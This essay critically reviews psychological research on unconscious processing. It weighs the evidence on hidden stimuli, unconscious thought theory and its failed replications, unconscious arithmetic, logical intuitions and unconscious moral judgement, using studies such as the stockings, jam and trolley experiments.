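Brain activity might contain information that doesn't show up in people's responses. Streicher, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, tested this with 16 studies that had used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They estimated how well the scans distinguished the hidden stimuli and compared this with how well the participants did. Of 80 conditions, eight showed an advantage for the scans, two showed an advantage for the participants, and 70 showed no significant difference. The original researchers had taken all 80 as evidence of unconscious processing.

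The largest advantage came from an awareness test on just five people. The experimenters kept faces and houses out of awareness with continuous flash suppression, in which a rapidly changing pattern shown to one eye stops people noticing a picture shown to the other. The estimated d′ was 0.69 for the scans and −0.05 for the participants. In a more typical study, of 43 people, the corresponding figures were 0.08 and 0.02.

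We should be as careful with the 70 conditions as with Dehaene's awareness tests, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there isn't one. Many of the awareness tests were too small for a precise comparison. Streicher and colleagues also had to estimate how much people vary in their sensitivity from a single study, because they rarely had the original data. They show that researchers have claimed more than their results support, but the brain may still process some hidden faces.

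The usual analysis could also miss unconscious effects. If a hidden number speeds up half the participants and slows down the other half by the same amount, the average effect is zero even though the number influenced everybody. In *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing*, Yaron, Faivre and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in 26 null results from eight studies. In one test, they split each person's trials into random halves many times and counted how often the effect went in the same direction in both halves. Someone the stimulus reliably slows down should be slower in both halves, while for someone it doesn't affect, the directions should match only about as often as expected by chance.

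This test and another they devised each found hidden effects in only two of the 26 cases. When they applied the same tests to 136 null results from other areas of psychology, they found effects in 62 and 69 per cent. That is decent evidence that the tests work, but most of the 136 results concerned how confident people were in their answers. One person may regularly feel surer when answering "left" and another when answering "right", and such habits could be much easier to detect than the effect of a barely visible word. Yaron and colleagues confirmed in simulations that experiments of the usual size have little power to find small effects, but calculated that they would still have expected more positive results if even one in eight of the datasets contained a real effect.

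### What should count as awareness?

All these comparisons assume that people who guess better than chance are at least slightly aware of what they are guessing about. *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* (Micher, Mazenko and Lamy, 2024) argues that this assumption can be wrong. Stimuli that participants rated as invisible affected only fast responses, while stimuli they saw affected both fast and slow responses. If participants had faintly seen the "invisible" stimuli, we would expect the two patterns to be more similar. So people may sometimes guess correctly because of information they aren't aware of.

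If so, Meyen's comparison could miss unconscious processing. The hidden number might unconsciously affect both a person's reaction times and her guesses, and the two sensitivities would then be equal even though she had seen nothing. But a researcher who relies on visibility ratings instead has to trust that people who say they saw nothing aren't just being cautious.

In *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), 32 researchers with different views tried to agree on how to run these experiments. They settled on ten recommendations and left nine questions open. They treat a stimulus as conscious if a person can report having perceived it, but acknowledge that some theorists think we can have experiences we cannot report. In a commentary, *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips replies that people would still disagree if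 everyone adopted the recommendations, because the dispute is partly about what consciousness is. This seems right about the guesses, since running more trials cannot settle whether a correct guess without any feeling of seeing counts as awareness.

### Asking people for their reasons

The judge knows which candidate is a man, but he may be wrong about why he chose him. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people are often wrong about the reasons for their choices. In their best-known experiment, they asked people to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. People tended to choose the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. When asked whether position had affected their choice, they said it hadn't.

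Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little access to the causes of their behaviour. When people explain their own behaviour, they rely on general theories about why people do things, and are rarely more accurate than an observer would be.

*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) repeats an objection that Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made in 1978. People usually looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. Suppose they followed the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last, prefer it". With identical stockings, this leads to the pair on the right, and position matters only because it determines the order. Someone who followed the rule could truthfully say that she was judging quality and ignoring position, so position would not be an unconscious influence on her choice.

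The objection doesn't show that people knew their rule. Nisbett and Wilson never asked participants whether they had compared the pairs in sequence, so we don't know what they would have said. The participants were also wrong that the last pair was better, even if they were right that they had chosen it for its quality. But the experiment can't show that their reasons were hidden from them, because Nisbett and Wilson asked about something that may not have been one of those reasons. Later studies found that people can predict their own responses better than observers can, which counts against Nisbett and Wilson's broader claim.

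Newell and Shanks list four requirements for a good measure of awareness. It should be reliable, meaning that things like the wish to please the experimenter don't affect the answers. It should also be relevant to what guided the behaviour, immediate enough that people haven't forgotten, and sensitive enough to help them remember, for instance by showing them the same materials again. To question the judge properly, we would ask him straight after each choice, with the CVs in front of him and no penalty for an embarrassing answer. We would also have to ask about the right thing, because if the man's sex made his experience look more impressive, the judge could correctly say that he chose him for his experience without being aware of what had made it persuasive.

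### From hidden numbers to an unconscious mind

A hidden number shown briefly is also a poor model of an unconscious wish. The wish that the cynics attribute to the drinker is supposed to last for years and affect his plans. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported in *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation* (1996) that hidden words reliably affected how people judged visible ones, but only if the visible word followed within about a tenth of a second. Hidden words, unlike visible ones, had no detectable effect on the next trial.

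Tsikandilakis, Bali and colleagues (2026), in *Remaking “The Unconscious” Paradigm, Act I*, argue that researchers have confused two ideas. One is subliminal perception, in which people respond to things they cannot perceive. The other is an "unconscious mind" that responds automatically to things people can perceive, before they become fully aware of them. In the first of three experiments, the team adjusted the display of emotional faces for each participant until that person detected them no better than chance. The team then found no effect of the faces on sweating, heart rate, facial expression or reported feelings, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the conclusion that there was none.

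In the other two experiments, people could see the faces. They reported feeling a bodily reaction before they recognised the emotion on the face, and they could not suppress the reaction when told to. Tsikandilakis and colleagues take this as support for the second idea. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because it relies on people's reports of which of two quick events came first. Someone who feels her heart speed up is also aware of the reaction, even if she doesn't yet know what caused it. A racing heart is also much simpler than the wishes and opinions Hanson and Alexander were arguing about.

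Stockart and colleagues deliberately exclude cases in which people see something but don't notice how it affects them. The judge and the drinker are both such cases. The drinker could have motives he doesn't know about even if every claim about hidden numbers is false. Showing that people can briefly process a number without seeing it would also give us no reason to think that anything in him prefers whiskey to his family. To find out about his motives, we would have to leave the bar in plain sight, change his route home on some evenings, and ask him as soon as he sat down what had made him come in.

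## Whether unconscious thought is rational

The drinker may honestly say he doesn't know why he came in. If something he was unaware of brought him there, we can still ask whether it did so rationally. Alexander and Hanson disagreed about whether the unconscious could be rational, but they never settled what "rational" meant.

In one sense, a process is rational if it produces good results. An experienced nurse may realise that a patient is getting worse before she can say which signs she noticed. In a stricter sense, rational thinking follows valid inference, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Someone who knows the last bus left at eleven and sees that it is midnight can infer that she has missed it. "Rational" can also describe someone who revises aims and beliefs for reasons, like a man who gives up plans to buy a boat after learning that he gets seasick.

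A process can have one of these abilities without the others. Migrating birds get good results, but presumably don't infer their route from premises. A conspiracy theorist may reason validly from a belief that nothing would persuade him to give up.

### Goals that have outlived their purpose

Alexander's main argument, in the comments on *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, was that his unconscious did not revise its aims when circumstances changed. It made him run from haunted houses and stopped him asking women out, but he doubted that avoiding either was an ultimate goal. He thought these were subgoals that had once served larger goals, such as avoiding danger and protecting his social status. Frightening places and public rejections may have been real threats to our ancestors. Alexander's conscious mind could work out that the house is safe today and that the worst a woman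 can do is say no, but his unconscious kept avoiding both.

Whether such behaviour is irrational depends on the larger goal. One commenter pointed out that if someone cares more about avoiding embarrassment than getting a date, keeping quiet is the right choice. But an observer who is free to pick the goal can make almost any behaviour look rational. We could get better evidence by checking whether the behaviour changes when the stakes do. If a shy man found it just as hard to write to a woman abroad who would never meet anyone he knew, his shyness would be doing little to protect his reputation.

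pjeby thought that most unconscious goals were either ones we share with our unconscious, such as staying alive, or ones we adopted at some point because they seemed useful. They persist, he said, until we understand what they were for and reconsider them. He compared this to the story of the Sirens, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. Some resistance to a change of mind is useful, since few people would finish a degree if one bad week were enough to cancel the goal. pjeby gave no evidence that unconscious goals respond to reconsideration in this way. If they do, Alexander's fears may be goals he hasn't examined properly, rather than goals that reasons can't reach.

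One commenter replied that the conscious mind has the same failings as the unconscious. A good example would be a wealthy man who works every weekend for money he will never need, and who has an argument ready for anyone who asks why. A reader in the thread gave a less convincing example, the decision to become a Catholic priest, which ends a person's genetic line. That is a mistake only if the person's aim is to spread his genes, and a priest may be pursuing exactly what he values.

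The general reply is still sound, and it leaves Alexander with the narrower claim that conscious thought can sometimes recognise when a goal is obsolete. This fits his original wording that conscious minds are "potentially" rational. He would need more evidence than a few persistent fears to show that unconscious processes can never do the same.

### Bees, grammar and chess

Alexander compared the unconscious to honeybees because we don't conclude from their complicated behaviour that they have human-level intelligence. A forager can dance to show her nestmates the direction and distance of a patch of flowers, but we don't assume she understands geometry. Alexander thought the unconscious behaves more like a bee than like a person.

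A commenter suggested that Alexander consider CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out computer programs. People could read them without being able to explain how, and programmers at the time could not write software that did as well. Alexander added two examples. A chess player has several dozen legal moves each turn but consciously considers only the best few, so something unconscious must have screened out the rest. He had also spoken grammatical English long before he studied grammar in high school, and he guessed that 99 per cent of his grammar still came from unconscious knowledge. He concluded that the issue was not whether the unconscious could perform complex tasks. He wasn't sure what the issue was, but suspected it had to do with being a person.

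Chess and grammar are strong evidence that unconscious processes can produce good results. They also make it harder to say that the conscious mind is rational on its own. A chess player who deliberates carefully is choosing from moves that an unconscious process has already selected, and may never find the winning move if that process left it out. One commenter thought that the unconscious merely lacked the connections needed for deliberation and reflection. On that view, a person deliberates with the help of many unconscious processes, so we can't compare conscious and unconscious thought as rivals.

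### The theory of unconscious thought

Three years before this exchange, the psychologists Dijksterhuis and Nordgren had proposed in *A Theory of Unconscious Thought* that the unconscious does deliberate, often better than conscious thought does. They defined unconscious thought as thinking about a task while one's attention is on something else. They recommended it for complicated decisions, such as choosing a house, and conscious thought for simple ones.

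Dijksterhuis and Nordgren began their argument with estimates that consciousness handles between 10 and 60 bits of information per second, while the whole human system handles about 11 million. They reasoned that someone who thinks consciously about four houses therefore has to ignore most of what she knows about them. They warned against taking the figures literally, but even the rough comparison is doubtful. Vision accounts for about 10 million of the 11 million bits, and being able to take in a detailed scene doesn't make someone good at comparing houses.

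The experiments were more persuasive. In one, people read 48 statements in random order, twelve about each of four apartments. One apartment had more good features than the others. Some people chose an apartment immediately, some had a few minutes to think first, and some spent those minutes on a distracting task. In the distracted group, 59 per cent chose the best apartment, compared with 47 per cent of those who had thought about it and 36 per cent of those who chose immediately.

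*What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, by Newell and Shanks in The MIT Press Reader, describes the best-known experiment on unconscious thought. People read about four fictional cars, one feature at a time, and could not look back. They then either solved anagrams or thought carefully about which car was best. Of those who solved anagrams, 60 per cent chose the best car, compared with only 25 per cent of those who thought carefully, which is what we would expect if they had picked at random.

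One objection is that the anagrams may simply have given people a rest. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren replied that people they distracted for seven minutes chose better between roommates than people they distracted for two. In another experiment, participants read about a man and then did a distracting task. Those who expected to be asked about him recalled similar behaviours together, such as the things that made him seem intelligent, while those who expected no questions did not. If these results are reliable, people were unconsciously working on the information in pursuit of a goal, which would make unconscious thought more like planning than Alexander supposed.

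Even so, Dijksterhuis and Nordgren credited the unconscious only with good results. They said explicitly that it cannot follow rules. If someone asks you for 13 × 14 and you go on holiday for two weeks without consciously thinking about it, you won't come back with the answer. An unconscious process can conform to a rule, as a falling apple conforms to the law of gravity, but it doesn't use the rule. For the same reason, they thought, the unconscious would treat rents of €595 and €605 as practically equal, even if the person had firmly set a limit of €600.

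Calling one car "the best" is also a problem because the experimenters counted good features, so cupholders could matter as much as fuel economy. Newell and Shanks report that when researchers asked people how important each feature was to them, most chose the car that their own ratings favoured, regardless of how they had spent the interval. In an earlier, similar test by Dijksterhuis, with roommates instead of cars, distracted people's choices agreed best with their own priorities, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

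### The replications

Other laboratories tried to repeat these findings, with mixed success. In 2011 Madelijn Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues combined the published and unpublished studies they could find. On average, distraction improved decisions by 0.218 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. The size of the effect seemed to depend on the kind of distracting task and how participants received the information, among other things. Failed replications might therefore have used conditions that weaken the effect.

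Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues tested this explanation in *On making the right choice* (2023, first published in 2015). They designed a large experiment to satisfy every condition that Strick's team had identified. Each of 399 students chose one of four cars and one of four apartments. In each set, the best option had nine good features out of twelve, two had six, and the worst had three. Before one choice, the students searched for hidden words in a grid of letters for three minutes. Before the other, they thought about the options, either for three minutes or for as long as they liked.

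Participants chose the best option 61.9 per cent of the time after being distracted by a word search and 58.2 per cent of the time after deliberating, a difference that was not significant. The experiment can't exclude a small benefit of distraction, but it is hard to reconcile with six earlier experiments by supporters of the theory, in which the figures were 62 per cent after distraction and 31 per cent after deliberation. Distracted people did equally well in both cases, but the poor performance of people who deliberated did not replicate.

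Chance can easily produce such a failure in a small experiment. Suppose that 60 per cent of people would choose the best car however they spent the interval, and an experimenter puts 20 people in each group. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then

√(0.6 × 0.4/20 + 0.6 × 0.4/20) ≈ 0.155,

or about 15 percentage points. A difference has to reach about 30 points to be significant, so if journals mostly publish significant results, readers will see only enormous effects, all of them flukes. With 200 people in each group, the standard error falls to about 5 points.

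The published record fits this pattern. Nieuwenstein and colleagues collected 61 comparisons of distraction with deliberation. Twelve significantly favoured distraction, all from studies with relatively small samples, while four significantly favoured deliberation and 45 found no significant difference. The average effect was 0.15 standard deviations, and it fell to 0.018 after a statistical correction for studies that may have gone unpublished. The correction fills in missing results by assuming that the full set would be symmetrical, so it is partly guesswork. The experiment with 399 students is better evidence because it doesn't depend on such guesses.

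Deliberation didn't do well either. Students who could think for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average, and those who had to keep thinking for three minutes did no better. They had to rely on their memories of 48 statements, each shown for two and a half seconds. Somebody choosing a real car can look up the fuel economy again, so these experiments may miss much of what makes conscious thought useful.

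### The theory's later defence

Garrison and Handley (2017), in *Not Merely Experiential*, tried to show that unconscious thought is more than a gut feeling. In an experiment with 319 students, those who had solved anagrams rated three potential roommates more accurately than those who had deliberated, but they were no better at choosing between them. In a second experiment with 136 participants, those who expected to have to solve a complicated logic problem after a distracting task did better on it than those who didn't. Garrison and Handley concluded that unconscious thought can be analytical. This would extend the theory to cover inference as well as good results, and it contradicts Dijksterhuis and Nordgren's claim that unconscious thought can't follow rules.

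Another explanation is that people who expect to need an answer keep thinking about the problem consciously when they are supposed to be doing something else. Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect*, asked 822 people in three apartment experiments what had been on their minds. People told to think about the apartments did so only about half the time. Those given an easy distracting task did so about 11 per cent of the time, or roughly 20 seconds of a three-minute interval, which is about as long as Nieuwenstein's students chose to deliberate.

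If those 20 seconds explained the benefit of distraction, we would expect people who spent more of the interval thinking about the apartments to make better judgements. Steindorf and colleagues found no such correlation. But because people can still think consciously about a problem while distracted, we can't tell from Garrison and Handley's experiment whether conscious or unconscious thought solved the logic problem.

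Steindorf and colleagues also got mixed results on whether distraction improves judgement. In their first experiment, distracted people made better judgements than people who deliberated. In the second, they did so only when the task was easy and the experimenters didn't interrupt it to ask people what they were thinking. In the third and largest, distraction made no difference. When they pooled the 408 people whose groups had received the same treatment in every experiment, the advantage of distraction was 0.15 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen distracted person would do better than a randomly chosen deliberator about 54 per cent of the time.

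The second experiment also included people who rated the apartments immediately after reading about them. The distracted groups did not do significantly better than this group. This comparison matters more than the one with deliberation, because unconscious thought is supposed to improve people's judgement while they are distracted. If people judge just as well without the period of distraction, we have no reason to think that anything useful happened during it.

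### When giving reasons makes judgement worse

Dijksterhuis and Nordgren were partly inspired by an older experiment, in which Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste five strawberry jams. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. The other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. Wilson and Schooler compared the students' rankings with those of trained tasters. The correlation was 0.55 for students who had not explained their tastes and 0.11 for those who had.

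One interpretation is that the real causes of our preferences are hidden from us, so when someone asks for reasons, we mention whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky the jam is, and then give it too much weight. Newell and Shanks object to this on several grounds in the MIT Press Reader. The students' reasons closely matched their own ratings, so they apparently knew what their ratings were based on, although they may also have wanted to appear consistent. Most tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, and by then they could have mixed up the flavours. In an early version of the study, students who gave their reasons after each jam agreed better with the experts, but there were only five such students.

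It is also odd to treat disagreement with experts as a mistake about what you like. Another experiment by Wilson and colleagues avoids this problem by measuring how happy people were with their own choices. People chose an art poster, and some had to analyse their reasons first. A few weeks later, those who had analysed their reasons were less happy with their poster than the others. So it seems likely that explaining a preference sometimes leads to worse choices.

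This still isn't evidence that the other students' unconscious minds reasoned well about jam. They tasted the jams consciously and may have judged them consciously too, without writing anything down. Wilson and Schooler concluded only that an unexamined choice is sometimes worth making.

### Inference from things people can't see

Arithmetic is a better test of inference, because the answer to a problem isn't contained in any one of its numbers. In 2012 Asael Sklar and colleagues reported that people could do subtraction unconsciously. They used continuous flash suppression to hide a problem such as 9 − 3 − 4 and then showed a visible number. People responded faster when the number was the correct answer, 2, than when it was a wrong answer, such as 5. If this is right, Dijksterhuis and Nordgren were wrong to say that the unconscious can't do arithmetic.

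Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data in 2018. The original analysis had treated the numbers used in the experiment as if they stood for all numbers. After allowing for differences between the numbers, Moors and Hesselmann found only weak evidence that the hidden sums had any effect. Sklar's team had found an effect for subtraction but not for addition, and a direct comparison of the two did not support this difference. Hidden numbers usually have more influence on responses to numbers close to them, so a hidden sum that comes to 2 should speed up responses to 3 more than responses to 8. The data didn't show this pattern. Moors and Hesselmann judged the evidence for unconscious arithmetic inconclusive, and noted that an attempt to replicate the effect had failed.

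Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers*, used a simpler task, in which they showed participants a hidden pair of numbers for 32 milliseconds and then a visible pair. Participants had to say whether the two visible numbers were on the same side of 5. They took 688 milliseconds on average when the correct answer was the same for both pairs, and 675 milliseconds when it was different. Li and colleagues inferred from this difference that people had unconsciously combined the hidden numbers.

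Matching pairs made people slower, although a hidden stimulus that calls for the same response as the visible one usually makes them faster when the two appear so close together in time. Li and colleagues had expected this reversal because earlier studies had found it with words and faces, and they suggested that it had to do with attention.

They also noticed a simpler explanation. If 2 and 4 precede 6 and 8, the relation stays the same, but both numbers change from below 5 to above it. If 1 and 6 precede 7 and 9, the relation changes, but only the left number crosses 5. People might be faster in the second case because fewer numbers have crossed 5, without having combined the numbers.

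To rule this out, Li and colleagues ran a second experiment in which a meaningless pattern sometimes replaced one of the hidden numbers. The number of crossings made no significant difference, but the data favoured no effect by only about three to one. The main analysis included 21 people and the second 18, so we need a larger study before concluding that people can relate two numbers they haven't seen. Even if they can, noticing a relation would be only a first step towards drawing a conclusion from it.

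One test with pictures found no sign that people unconsciously process whether objects are related. In *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness*, Palgi, Bester-Arest and colleagues (2025) showed people one pair of objects, then asked whether a second pair was related, like a camera and a tripod, or unrelated, like fireworks and chewing gum. When people could see the first pair, they answered in 1,419 milliseconds if both pairs were related or both were unrelated, and in 1,583 milliseconds otherwise. When the first pair was hidden from awareness, the times were 1,415 and 1,414 milliseconds.

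The visible pair took two seconds to fade in, and the hidden pair's influence might have worn off by then. Palgi and colleagues therefore recorded the brain's electrical activity while the hidden pair was on the screen and just afterwards. They looked for a signal that normally differs between related and unrelated things, and found no difference in groups of 24 and 45 people. People can learn that cameras go with tripods by association alone, so recognising such a pair unconsciously should be easier than doing subtraction unconsciously. The null result makes Sklar's claim less plausible, though the two teams hid their stimuli in different ways.

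### Fast logic

Most reasoning in daily life starts from premises that people can see or hear. The psychologist Wim De Neys has studied how people reason when they have no time to think such premises through. In one well-known problem he has used, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the total $1.20.

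De Neys and colleagues found that people who gave the wrong answer were less confident in it than in their answer to a similar problem without the trap. They seemed to sense that something was wrong, even though they didn't correct it. De Neys argued in 2012 that people have logical intuitions, which detect conflicts with simple principles of logic or probability before deliberate reasoning begins.

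In 2017 Bence Bago and De Neys tested how early people reach the right answer. They gave people problems that set logic against belief. For example, it doesn't follow from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water" that roses are flowers, although they are. People had to answer within a few seconds while also remembering a pattern of dots, which left them little capacity for careful thought. They could then answer again, taking as long as they liked. Most of those who were right after deliberating had already been right the first time.

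These results are the best evidence that something like valid inference can happen without deliberation. But the inference may still have been conscious, since the participants read the premises consciously and a few seconds is enough for a conscious thought. The loss of confidence is more relevant to the unconscious, because people can feel doubtful without knowing why.

The intuitions may also respond to whether an argument looks valid rather than whether it is. Omid Ghasemi and colleagues (2022) gave people invalid arguments whose structure resembled that of valid ones. The resemblance interfered with judgements of whether a conclusion was believable as much as real validity did. In Dijksterhuis and Nordgren's terms, such intuitions conform to logic in familiar cases without following it. They would usually lead to good results, because arguments that look valid often are, but they would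 fail when an argument only looked valid.

An intuition of this kind could still help someone revise a belief. Suppose the drinker tells himself that one glass never hurt anyone, so another won't hurt him. He may feel uneasy before he can say that the same argument would justify a tenth glass. Alexander described the unconscious mainly as the source of urges that his conscious mind had to resist. Here it would help the drinker notice a bad argument for giving in to an urge, although he would still have to work out what was wrong with the argument.

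## Whether the unconscious makes moral judgements

The drinker may also feel uneasy when he tells his wife he had to work late, before he has thought about the fact that he is lying. This time there is no bad argument for him to notice. His unease may be a moral judgement, depending on how much a moral judgement requires.

Making a moral judgement requires, at the least, reacting to things that matter morally, such as someone's pain. A toddler who cries when another child falls over does this, even if she doesn't think anyone has done wrong. Applying a moral principle that one can't state is more demanding. A woman might always judge lies more harshly than misleading silences without noticing that she does, much as English speakers follow rules of adjective order that they can't state. Grasping something as a moral reason is more demanding still. A drinker does this if he sees his wife's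 trust as a reason to tell her the truth, whether or not he wants to. Alexander wrote in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* that conscious minds are "informed by morality" and unconscious ones aren't, but he didn't say which of these abilities the unconscious lacks.

### Alexander's charge and Sotala's reply

Alexander complained that unconscious morality favours people who are nearby and photogenic, and ignores how many people are affected. People do both. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much people would pay to save birds from drowning in ponds of oil. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Deborah Small and colleagues (2007) gave people $5 and a chance to donate some of it. Those who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people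 gave $1.14.

However, the participants made these decisions consciously, and nobody rushed them. The results show that people neglect numbers, but not that the unconscious causes this or that conscious thought corrects it. When Small's team explained the bias beforehand, participants gave less to the girl and no more to the millions.

In a more general reply to Alexander in 2011, Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and the mind, argued that our conscious ethics is an imperfect model of moral verdicts that unconscious processes produce. We notice how we react to various cases and propose a principle that fits. When a philosopher thinks of a case in which the principle gives an answer we can't accept, we change the principle.

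Sotala's example was the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which follows from the principle that the better of two populations is the one with more total wellbeing. Ten billion people with 100 units of wellbeing each have 1 trillion units, while two trillion people with 1 unit each, whose lives are barely worth living, have 2 trillion. The principle therefore implies that the second population is better. Many people find this repugnant and look for another principle. Sotala concluded that our unconscious knows our ethics better than our conscious mind does, though he granted that the conscious mind sometimes insists on its own version.

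This is a fair description of how much of moral philosophy works, and it is a problem for Alexander. If he disregards the verdicts that come from unconscious processes, he loses much of the evidence for his conscious principles. But something can be evidence for a judgement without being one, just as a patient's pain helps a doctor reach a diagnosis but is not itself a diagnosis. Alexander could also say that Sotala's example illustrates his complaint. Nobody can picture two trillion lives, and people would probably recoil just as much if there were a thousand times as many. We would have more reason to trust such verdicts if they followed a consistent principle.

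### Principles that people apply but can't state

In *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested three principles, which hold that harm is worse when it is caused by an action rather than an omission, when it is intended as a means to a goal rather than foreseen as a side effect, and when it involves physical contact with the victim. People read pairs of stories online that differed in only one of these respects and rated how permissible each act was. The researchers then showed them a pair they had judged differently and asked them to explain why.

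People's ratings followed all three principles, but their explanations often left some of them out. Roughly four in five people could identify the difference between acting and failing to act, and three in five could identify physical contact. Only about a third mentioned the difference between a means and a side effect. Some of those who mentioned contact also said it shouldn't matter, so they had applied a principle they rejected once they noticed it.

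In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues looked more closely at means and side effects, using thousands of answers to four stories about a runaway train that will kill five people.

| What the person can do | Share who call it permissible |
|---|---|
| Turn the train onto a side track, where it will kill one man | 85% |
| Push a heavy man in front of the train | 12% |
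| Turn the train onto a loop that leads back to the five, where a heavy man's body will stop it | 56% |
| Turn the train onto the same loop, where a heavy object will stop it but a man is standing in front | 72% |

The first two stories differ in several ways, including physical contact, but the two loop stories are nearly identical. In both, someone turns the train and one man dies, but his body is needed to stop the train only in the first loop story. That difference changed the result by 16 percentage points, and most people failed to give a justification that could account for their judgements. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* reports that men and women of different ages, in both Russian and Western samples, followed all three principles.

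One explanation is what *Early ethics* calls a universal moral grammar, a set of innate principles that guide our intuitions automatically. Cushman and Young (2011) offer a less ambitious one. They found that whether someone acts or fails to act, and whether a harm is a means or a side effect, also affects people's non-moral judgements. People think that someone who acts causes the harm more than someone who lets it happen, and that someone who uses a death as a means intends it more than someone who brings it about as a side effect.

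If Cushman and Young are right, people may be applying the principle that it is worse to cause harm intentionally, which almost anyone can state. But people can't explain why one death looks more intentional than the other. The unconscious part of the process would therefore be a judgement about causes and intentions, not a specifically moral one. Much of the agreement between Russians and Westerners might then come from a shared understanding of what it means to do something on purpose.

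### Julie and Mark

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks moral reasoning usually comes after the judgement. In Haidt's model, as described in *Intelligent Automaticity in Moral Judgment and Decision-Making* (Ferrin, 2016), a situation causes a quick intuition, the intuition causes a judgement, and people look for reasons if someone asks for them. Haidt allows that reasons can change a judgement, but thinks this happens mostly when another person offers them.

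Haidt's best-known evidence comes from a 2000 study in which he, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 students. In one story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many ran out of reasons but didn't change their minds, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

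Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) replied that the students did have reasons. Many people reasonably doubt that such an encounter would be harmless, even if the story says it was. Others think it is wrong to break a basic social norm even if nobody gets hurt, and Haidt did not count this as a proper reason. When Royzman's team accounted for both, only one of 53 participants was still dumbfounded.

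Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2020) thought this went too far. People readily agree with a reason an experimenter offers them, but that doesn't show they based their judgement on it. Many who agreed that the siblings' act was wrong because it might cause harm had not given that reason themselves, or did not object to other risky activities, such as contact sports. In 2023 the same group reported that people could be less likely to give reasons when they had to hold something else in mind. This suggests that finding a reason takes effort, which we would expect if the judgement often comes first.

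A student who can give no reasons for her moral judgement is still aware of the judgement and can report it, though she may be unaware of its basis. Dumbfounding is therefore evidence that conscious moral judgements can have unconscious causes, but not that some part of her makes moral judgements she doesn't know about. Her judgement may still be good. Ferrin argues that an intuition can express values a person acquired without deliberating, and that we can assess the intuition by those values even if the person can't put them into words.

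### Judging in a hurry

If Alexander is right that the unconscious ignores numbers, people who have no time to think should be less willing to sacrifice one person to save five. The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene predicts the same thing for a different reason. He thinks we have an automatic emotional aversion to harming the one, and need controlled reasoning to override it. Some experiments, mostly small ones, have found that rushing or distracting people makes them less likely to choose the "utilitarian" option, the one that does the most good overall.

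*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) tested this with more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. In four separate dilemmas, everyone chose whether to throw a switch to divert a trolley from five workmen to one, push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley, divert deadly fumes from three patients to one, and throw an injured man out of a sinking lifeboat. In one experiment, 1,102 people had to either answer each dilemma within 35 seconds or wait 35 seconds before answering. In the other, 311 students answered with or without a demanding mental task. The table shows the percentage who gave the utilitarian answer.

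| Dilemma | Hurried | Delayed | Mental load | No load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66 | 59 | 67 | 72 |
| Footbridge | 25 | 15 | 9 | 11 |
| Fumes | 59 | 55 | 69 | 80 |
| Lifeboat | 46 | 51 | 73 and 23 | 70 and 18 |
| Average | 48.6 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 50.7 |

(The load experiment used two versions of the lifeboat story, because in the original the injured man would have died anyway.)

Neither time pressure nor mental load had a significant effect on the average. Participants also chose four times between keeping a sum of money and giving it to a charity. They gave it away 44 per cent of the time when they had to hurry and 46 per cent when they had to wait. With a mental load they gave it away 62 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent without one. Neither difference was significant.

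Answers to some individual dilemmas did shift, though not consistently. People in a hurry were more willing to push the stranger and to throw the switch, which is the opposite of what Greene and Alexander would predict. People under mental load were less willing to divert the fumes.

The experiment is a weaker test of unconscious judgement than its size suggests. Most people can read one of these stories in 35 seconds and still have time to think about it. Tinghög and colleagues checked that time pressure makes people more intuitive, but they did so with a jellybean puzzle and a seven-second limit. In the load experiment, some of the students had only watched a silent video beforehand while trying to ignore words on the screen, and they said this was barely more tiring than watching the video normally.

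In 2019, Bago and De Neys had people answer moral dilemmas twice, as in their logic experiment, first under pressure that made it harder to deliberate and then at leisure. Most of those who ended up with the utilitarian answer had already given it the first time. People can therefore take numbers into account intuitively, at least when the numbers are as small as one and five. Their intuitions may still be the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000.

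### Moral words and faces

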